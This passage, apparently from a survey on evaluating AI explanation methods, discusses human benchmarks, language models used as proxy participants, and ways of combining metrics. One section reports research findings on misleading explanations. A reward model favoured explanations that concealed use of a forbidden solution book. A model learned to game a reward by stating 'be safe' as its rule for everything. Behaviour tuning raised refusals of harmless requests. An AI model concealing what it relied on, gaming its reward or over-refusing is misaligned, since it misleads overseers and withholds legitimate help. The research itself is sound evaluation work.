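The rank correlation (tau) between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with an uncertainty range of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, about 65% of the 4,005 pairs were in the same order on both measures, compared with 50% expected by chance. When Wang and colleagues selected features for their effect on the model's next-word predictions, steering improved greatly, but its link with interpretability vanished. A developer who wants to control a model should therefore test steering directly. The interpretability score could still measure understanding, because people can understand a feature that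 is useless for steering.

### A human benchmark for image features

Colin and colleagues measured how well people understand features that sparse autoencoders extracted from six vision models. For each feature, they showed people a synthetic image and nine natural images that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps of where it fires in the natural images. People then either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new image, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

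| Model | Click score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what the features were. A program trained to reproduce people's confidence would therefore have ranked DINOv2 first.

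One automated measure did much better. Colin and colleagues calculated how concentrated each feature's heatmap was, using a formula that compares the sum of its *n* pixel values with the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$H=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\frac{\sum_i |x_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

The concentration *H* is 0 when all the pixels have the same value and 1 when only one pixel is active. If two of four pixels are equally active, it is 0.59. Across the six models, average concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.82 with agreement between descriptions. This makes sense, because a feature that fires on one part of an object gives people something definite to point at or name. But six models are very few, and concentration was one of nine quantities compared with the human scores, so the result needs to be confirmed on other models.

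The study also found shortcuts in a test with human participants. In an older test of image features, people saw images that strongly activated a feature and images that barely did, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the feature. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong image. In the original test, the first model scored higher, 83% to 80%. After subtracting these baselines, the second model scored higher, about 26 points to 23.

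### Language models in the role of participants

Kenny and colleagues go further than simulation tests and ask whether language models can replace human participants in a range of experiments that involve explanations. They adapted five human studies and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. The tasks included improving a classifier, learning from explanations and deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

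They don't expect the models to reproduce people's scores exactly, only the order of the explanations. Two badly calibrated thermometers can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. Let μ be people's average score with an explanation and ε the error in the language model's estimate of it. The order of explanations *i* and *j* is certain to survive if the errors differ by less than the true scores do:

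$$|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

In one of the human studies, people learned to judge whether someone was over the alcohol limit. They were right 63.6% of the time when they saw explanations of what would have changed the result, 61.4% when they saw causal explanations, and 59.0% when they saw no explanation. A language model that overestimated all three figures by 20 points would still rank them correctly, but the top two would swap if it overestimated the figure for causal explanations by three points more than the highest figure. Automated rankings are therefore least reliable when methods have similar results, which is often when a developer most needs help choosing.

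The human study on improving a classifier compared only three types of explanation, so half of all possible orders would correlate positively with the human one. Of the 14 language models, 12 produced a positively correlated order, but the correlation's margin of error excluded zero for only five models.

Comparisons outside interpretability show a similar pattern. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites two sets of social science experiments in which language models' predicted effects correlated with the effects on people at roughly 0.85 and 0.5. The models overestimated the size of the effects in both sets.

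Reliance has proved harder to reproduce. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used a study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI sounded very certain, moderately certain or uncertain. When it sounded very certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, while one language model did so 5.2% of the time and another 94.8%. When the AI sounded uncertain, people's reliance fell to 14.6%, but the second model still relied on it 83.3% of the time.

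Wang and Hu then tried larger models and a different way of reading off their choices. The best of these was wrong about the rate of reliance by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, a larger error than the 4.6 points from assuming no differences. Repeating the study with new people would be expected to give an error of about 3.5 points. Another model ordered the 15 combinations of subject and certainty much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its rates were off by 30.9 points. All the models in this experiment date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

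### Understanding, intuition and trust without people

An automated score can stand in for understanding more plausibly than for intuition or trust, as long as understanding means being able to predict what a model or feature will do. Both people and programs can make such predictions, and anyone can check them against the model's behaviour. The agreement between GPT-5-mini and three people is encouraging evidence, but it applies only to short descriptions of features in one language model. Before using a judge or simulator for another kind of explanation, an evaluator should compare it with people on a sample and check that it beats a baseline without the explanation. A perturbation test can't replace human participants in this way because it measures only whether an explanation reflects the model.

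Intuition is much harder to automate. Calculating the information transfer rate requires response times, and a program's running time depends on its hardware and the length of the input, so it doesn't show how quickly a person would see the answer. Human response times also need careful interpretation. Biessmann and Refiano found in the experiment with masked faces that people answered quickly when almost everything was hidden, because most could see they had no chance. They slowed down when about 15% of the pixels were visible and the task became difficult but possible. A program could learn to predict these times, but only from response times recorded from people.

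Perceived trust depends on the person, but most automated scores use no information about people. Suppose nurses trust a diagnostic system and radiologists distrust it, although both groups see the same explanations. A perturbation test would produce the same score for both groups because the images, classifier and highlighted pixels are identical. The score could reflect the difference in trust only if the test included data about the users.

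A language model can answer a trust questionnaire, and its answers may resemble people's because it has learned from a great deal of human writing. In one experiment by Kenny and colleagues, GPT-5 rated how much it would want to watch a film after seeing different explanations for the recommendation. Its average ratings for six kinds of explanation correlated at 0.90 with people's. But its answers are predictions of what people would say, and an evaluator can only check their accuracy by asking people. She could also fit a program directly to people's trust ratings. Its scores would then reflect whatever influenced those ratings, including confident wording that taught people nothing, and she would need new ratings before using it for a different group of users.

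## Choosing between one combined score and several separate ones

A thorough test of an interpretability method produces several scores, such as the share of correct predictions, the share of bad advice that people reject and the average questionnaire rating. Methods often rank differently on each score, but a developer or hospital has to pick one method. It can combine the scores into a single number, or keep them separate and decide which matters most.

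### The case for one number

Schmidt and Biessmann wanted a common measure so that researchers could compare methods across studies and developers would have a target. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, add that without standard metrics it will be hard to check whether AI systems comply with laws such as the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent.

Developers of translation systems have long had such a target, BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. Scores designed for a particular application have let developers build and adjust systems without human feedback, according to *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025).

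A number chosen in advance also stops researchers from running many tests and publishing the one that suits them. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how easy this is. They compared three methods on images of handwritten digits with a perturbation test that hides the highest-ranked pixels first. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Hidden pixels replaced by random noise | Hidden pixels blurred |
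|---|---|---|
| Layerwise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Researchers commonly use both replacements, but switching from one to the other moves layerwise relevance propagation from last place to first. An evaluator also has to choose how many pixels to hide at a time, how to summarize the results, and how to put different methods' importance values on a common scale. Three acceptable options for each of these four choices would produce 81 versions of the test.

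Choosing among measures creates a similar problem. If two methods are equally good and an evaluator compares them on five unrelated measures, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a difference with p < 0.05.

But the protection against this comes from the commitment, and an evaluator can commit to several measures as easily as to one. She also has to commit to the settings, because "a perturbation test" would still leave her 81 versions to pick from. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking explanation methods across many settings instead of relying on one. Averaging the ranks in the table would put saliency first (1.5), followed by layerwise relevance propagation (2) and Kernel SHAP (2.5).

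### The case for several

A combined score can rise for reasons that call for different responses. If the information transfer rate goes up, people may have become more accurate or only faster, and a developer who wants to improve the method needs to know which. A combined score can also stay the same while one part gets much worse.

Researchers have used common scores for text generation for decades, and their experience offers little encouragement for a universal interpretability score. Oliva and colleagues describe the record of ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries. One team found that the variant that counts single shared words agreed worst with human judges on a set of news summaries, while another found that it agreed best on a different dataset. Automatic scores have also been better at identifying bad systems than at telling good systems from middling ones. Oliva and colleagues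 recommend choosing scores for the task at hand and using several that complement each other.

Seth and Sankarapu want standards, but even they ask for benchmarks specific to fields such as healthcare and finance. A standard set of measures would allow comparison across studies just as well as a single standard score, as long as everyone reported the whole set.

A hospital that receives five separate scores still has to decide how much weight to give each one. If nobody writes down how to do that, the most forceful person in the meeting may decide. A combined score makes the trade-offs visible, provided that its designers publish how they combined the parts.

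### Two meanings of a combined score

A combined score may be an estimate of one hidden quality that causes all the measures. In a mathematics exam, for example, a student's ability affects her answer to every question, so students who get one question right tend to get the others right, and adding up the marks averages out slips and lucky guesses. Replacing one question with a similar one makes little difference. If students' results on the questions didn't correlate, there would be no reason to think the total measured a single ability.

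The other kind of combined score is a weighted sum that expresses priorities. A ranking of cities might combine rents, air quality and crime, which don't have to correlate or share one hidden cause. But the weights define what the score means, so leaving out crime would change what the ranking measures.

Understanding, appropriate reliance and perceived understanding do not seem to be effects of one hidden quality. People who felt able to predict a classifier were hardly better at predicting it than people who did not, and explanations that did equally well on a simulation test led to different decisions. An evaluator could reasonably average two simulation tests to estimate how well people predict a model. If she adds reliance and questionnaire ratings to that average, the weights reflect her priorities, and she has to defend them.

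The information transfer rate also has hidden weights, because halving the response time raises it as much as doubling the information in each answer, a trade-off a radiologist probably wouldn't accept.

### How weights decide the winner

Suppose an evaluator has scored two methods from 0 to 1 on three measures:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.40 | 0.60 |
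| Perceived understanding | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Average with equal weights** | 0.600 | 0.617 |
| **Average with double weight on understanding** | 0.675 | 0.613 |

B scores higher with equal weights, and A scores higher when understanding counts double. A overtakes B once the weight on understanding rises from a third of the total to more than about 37%. Few people could justify choosing 33% over 38%, so a report that gives only the winner doesn't show how easily the result could change.

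The scale of each measure matters as much as its weight. If understanding is the share of correct answers to yes/no questions, guessing scores 0.5. An evaluator might sensibly rescale it so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Method A then gets 0.8 for understanding and B gets 0.2. With equal weights, A now wins by 0.57 to 0.48, even though the weights and data are the same.

The evaluator could also use a harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals and so penalizes low scores heavily:

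$$H=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_1}+\frac{1}{s_2}+\frac{1}{s_3}}$$

On the original scores, A gets 0.53 and B gets 0.62, because A's 0.4 for reliance lowers its result. B stays ahead even if understanding counts twice (0.61 to 0.60).

Minimum thresholds prevent a strong score from making up for an unacceptable one. If the evaluator requires at least 0.5 for appropriate reliance, A fails, however well people understand it. If she also requires 0.7 for understanding, B fails too, so neither method is good enough. Every average above would still have ranked one of them first. The drawback is that 0.49 fails and 0.51 passes, even when the margin of error is 0.05. Someone also has to justify where the threshold is set.

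A profile reports all three scores with their margins of error, without combining them. Readers can then apply their own weights, which they can't do if they see only the total. If one method is at least as good on every measure, readers can choose it without any weights. Otherwise, the profile shows what each choice gives up. Here, choosing B means losing 0.3 in understanding to gain 0.2 in appropriate reliance and 0.15 in perceived understanding.

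### Which ratings can be combined

Some measures overlap so much that reporting all of them adds little. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, using 30 explanations of what a person could change to get a different result from a model. One explanation was that a woman who worked part-time would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. People rated each explanation on overall satisfaction and seven specific qualities. The analysis covers 196 of the 206 participants.

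A weighted sum of the seven ratings accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. When Domnich and colleagues tested such sums on explanations that they had not used to set the weights, the figure was still about 72%. These are the weights, along with how strongly each rating was tied to a common factor that the ratings shared:

| Rating | Weight in predicting satisfaction | Link to the common factor |
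|---|---|---|
| Trust that the change would work | 0.362 | 0.79 |
| Feasibility of the change | 0.358 | 0.78 |
| Completeness | 0.170 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | 0.080 | 0.03 |
| Consistency | 0.067 | 0.77 |
| Fairness | 0.017 | 0.69 |
| Understandability of the wording | −0.069 | 0.37 |

Five of the ratings were strongly linked to the common factor, so people seem to have had a general impression of each explanation that affected all five. Without trust and feasibility, the remaining ratings still accounted for 58% of the variation. An evaluator who wants to know only how satisfied people are could therefore ask far fewer questions. This would reduce the burden on participants, who took an average of 42 minutes to rate the 30 explanations.

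Understandability and complexity fit less well into a single score. Complexity seems unrelated to everything else, perhaps partly because its scale ran from −2 for "too simple" to 2 for "too complex", with the ideal at 0. If people dislike both extremes, a straight-line fit will show almost no relationship even when complexity matters a lot.

The weight for fairness shows why an evaluator shouldn't use such weights to set priorities. Raising fairness from the lowest rating to the highest, with the other ratings unchanged, would add less than 0.1 points to predicted satisfaction on a six-point scale. Yet every explanation that people rated as unfair also got a low satisfaction rating. Fairness got a small weight because the other ratings already contained most of the same information, so the small weight doesn't mean that a bank can ignore discrimination.

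All eight ratings were opinions from the same people, so the study shows that one opinion can largely replace several others, but not that opinions can replace measures of correct predictions or good decisions. People with medical or machine-learning backgrounds also had different rating patterns, so weights from one group may not suit another.

### Tuning explanations to a score

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Experiments in which researchers tuned explanations show when this happens, because the researchers also recorded measures they weren't trying to raise.

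**Tuning to approval.** In an early example, *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to advise judges on whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail. They had asked 47 law students what information such a model should use. The students most often wanted previous jail terms and missed court dates, and most often rejected race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then generated explanations that included or left out these features. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

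| What students saw | Matches the model's outputs | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both rejected and wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with wanted features only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are very large. The most trusted explanation was false about what the model used. It could still match 98% of the outputs because other facts about a defendant can indirectly reveal race and gender. It would have received an excellent score on a measure that combined approval with matching outputs. It would also have done very well on an ordinary simulation test, since anyone who followed it would usually predict the right output. A test that changed only a defendant's race would have had a much better chance of revealing the error.

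Language models can produce misleading explanations without anyone designing them to. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a model algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, but told it not to use them. A reward model, trained to score responses as people would, then picked the best of 16 responses to each problem. This raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, but lowered the share of explanations that mentioned using the book from 2.7% to 1.7%.

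That fall is only about three answers among 254 problems, and part of the gain in accuracy may not come from the book, because picking the best of 16 answers helps even without one. The reward model's scores are better evidence that it favoured concealment, because it rewarded correct answers highly when they did not mention the book and penalized those that did. In a second task, the language model chose "his" or "her" for people in various professions and was told to avoid stereotypes. Selection raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions that the profession had played a part rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the solution or the profession.

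**Tuning to predictability.** A score based on predictions is harder to game because the evaluator checks the predictions against what the model does. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to state rules for when it refuses requests. Several copies of a language model, each told to judge by a different ethical theory, scored how well the rules matched the trained model's behaviour. A model from a different company then used the rules to predict refusals on 400 borderline requests.

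| | Before training | After training the rules | After training the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain in correct predictions | −0.09 | 0.81 | −0.29 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 15% | Somewhat fewer | 0.5% |

Training the rules worked. A value of 0.81 means that a predictor that was right 70% of the time without the rules would be right about 94% of the time with them. The predictor played no part in the training, so the rules were not merely tuned to the original judges. General knowledge and the rate of refusing harmless requests hardly changed.

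Training the behaviour to match the rules also raised the judges' score, but the rules then made predictions less accurate. A predictor that was right 70% of the time without them would be right only about 61% of the time with them. The language model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A developer who looked only at the judges' score would have considered both kinds of training a success.

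Even the successful version needed safeguards. When Pres and colleagues rewarded only agreement between rules and behaviour, the language model often learned to give "be safe" as its rule in every situation. Almost any behaviour fits that rule, so it predicts almost nothing about what the model will do.

An explanation's usefulness can also depend on who is making the predictions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained language models to explain their own behaviour. Their explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Averaging the results across all predictors could have hidden the harm to the strong ones.

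These experiments favour predictability over approval as a target, but none of them tested whether people could make better predictions after the tuning. They also suggest that a developer should keep at least one measure and a set of test cases out of the tuning. If the target rises and the held-out measure doesn't, she has probably improved only the score.

### What researchers do now

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed automated metrics and found 362 sources proposing new metrics or variants. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups, 32 of which measure a single property. Eighteen groups directly measure whether an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, so even this property has no agreed measure. Twenty-five groups apply to methods that score parts of the input, so a researcher who can choose among them has many chances to find a flattering result.

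Some studies combine metrics with weighted sums or harmonic means, but Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to do it. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, so minimum requirements are also hard to justify. They advise using several complementary metrics and comparing each with a random or naive baseline. They also warn about circular evaluation. Some methods generate an explanation by searching for the smallest change to the input that alters the output, so a high score for small changes shows only that the search worked.

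Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* that anyone who introduces a metric should publish a standard card about it. They read eleven surveys and found that researchers often don't say which property a metric measures or under what conditions its results hold. Researchers also rarely test how sensitive a metric is or discuss its disagreements with other metrics, and they don't always publish code. The card has a field for each of these, as well as for known failures and "gaming risk", meaning how a method could score well without getting better.

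One example is a perturbation test. A method could do well on it by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look so unnatural that the classifier's confidence drops sharply. A card for the information transfer rate would have to mention that highlights can give away the label and that the rate can favor hasty readers over careful ones.

The card's most useful field for choosing among scores requires researchers to state which property takes priority when metrics disagree, and why. A weighted sum might hide that priority. But Gipiškis and Kurasova have not tested whether cards improve evaluations. The metric's inventors would also be the ones filling in the cards, and they may overlook its weaknesses or prefer not to disclose them.

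### An evaluation plan for two users

An evaluator can get most of the benefits of a single number by basing the decision on one main measure and rejecting any explanation that fails on one of a few others. She chooses these measures before collecting data, based on what the user will do with the explanation. The user might be a developer who wants to find out why her language model makes certain mistakes, or a clinician who gets advice from a model that looks for fractures on X-rays.

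| | Developer looking for faults | Clinician receiving advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Gain in correct predictions of whether a change to the input will remove the fault | Share of initial disagreements with the model that end in the right answer |
| Can veto | Equal gain from explanations of other cases; too many additional false leads | Fewer right answers kept against wrong advice; too much additional time; clinicians unwilling to use it |
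| Reported only | Satisfaction, perceived understanding | Perceived trust, perceived understanding |

If the vetoes don't apply, the developer would choose method A from the earlier example because people understand it better, and the clinician would choose B. Neither has to decide how much reliance a given gain in understanding is worth.

The developer's baseline should be what she can already see without the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues show how to test against such a baseline. A program looked for odd behaviour in a language model's responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a language model wrongly described a function's range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another language model then predicted which edits would change the behaviour, using either the conversation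 alone or the conversation plus an interpretability tool.

None of the three tools tested improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers deliberately trained a fault into a model. A planted fault often shows up as something unrelated to the prompt, which makes it easier to spot. The developer should therefore test on faults that arose on their own, like the ones she wants to find.

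The first test can use a language model as the predictor. Each investigation costs $1–2 and yields up to four test questions, so 1,000 questions would cost at least $250–500. If the predictor is right about 70% of the time, a comparison on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A tool that passes should then go to a smaller test with engineers, since they may use it differently than the model does.

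She vetoes the tool if explanations of unrelated cases help just as much as explanations of the case at hand, because the content of the explanation then can't be the reason for the gain. She also vetoes it if it makes people blame too many harmless parts of the input. How many are too many depends on how long she needs to check a false lead. Her satisfaction doesn't count toward the decision, but a low rating may mean that a good tool is badly presented.

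**The clinician.** Clinicians first judge each X-ray alone, then see the model's advice and give a final answer. One group gets the advice with explanations and another gets it without. Suppose each group initially disagrees with the model 1,000 times:

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's advice when it was right | 420 of 700 (60%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |
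| Kept their own answer when the model was wrong | 210 of 300 (70%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| **Right in the end** | 630 of 1,000 (63%) | 710 of 1,000 (71%) |

The explanations come out eight points ahead on the deciding measure, but they trigger the first veto. With the explanations, clinicians kept their right answers less often when the model was wrong. The drop was 20 points, well beyond its margin of error of about eight if the cases are independent. The explanations seem to have made clinicians more compliant rather than better at recognizing mistakes.

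Under this veto, 80 fewer patients would have received the right diagnosis than with the explanations. A hospital might accept the greater compliance if it were sure that the model would stay this good. But the explanations help only if the model is right in most disagreements. With the same behaviour, they would make no difference if it were right in half, and would do harm if it were right in fewer. That could happen when the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat a different group of patients. The hospital should therefore decide before the trial how large a fall it will tolerate, and repeat the test whenever the model, the equipment or the patients change.
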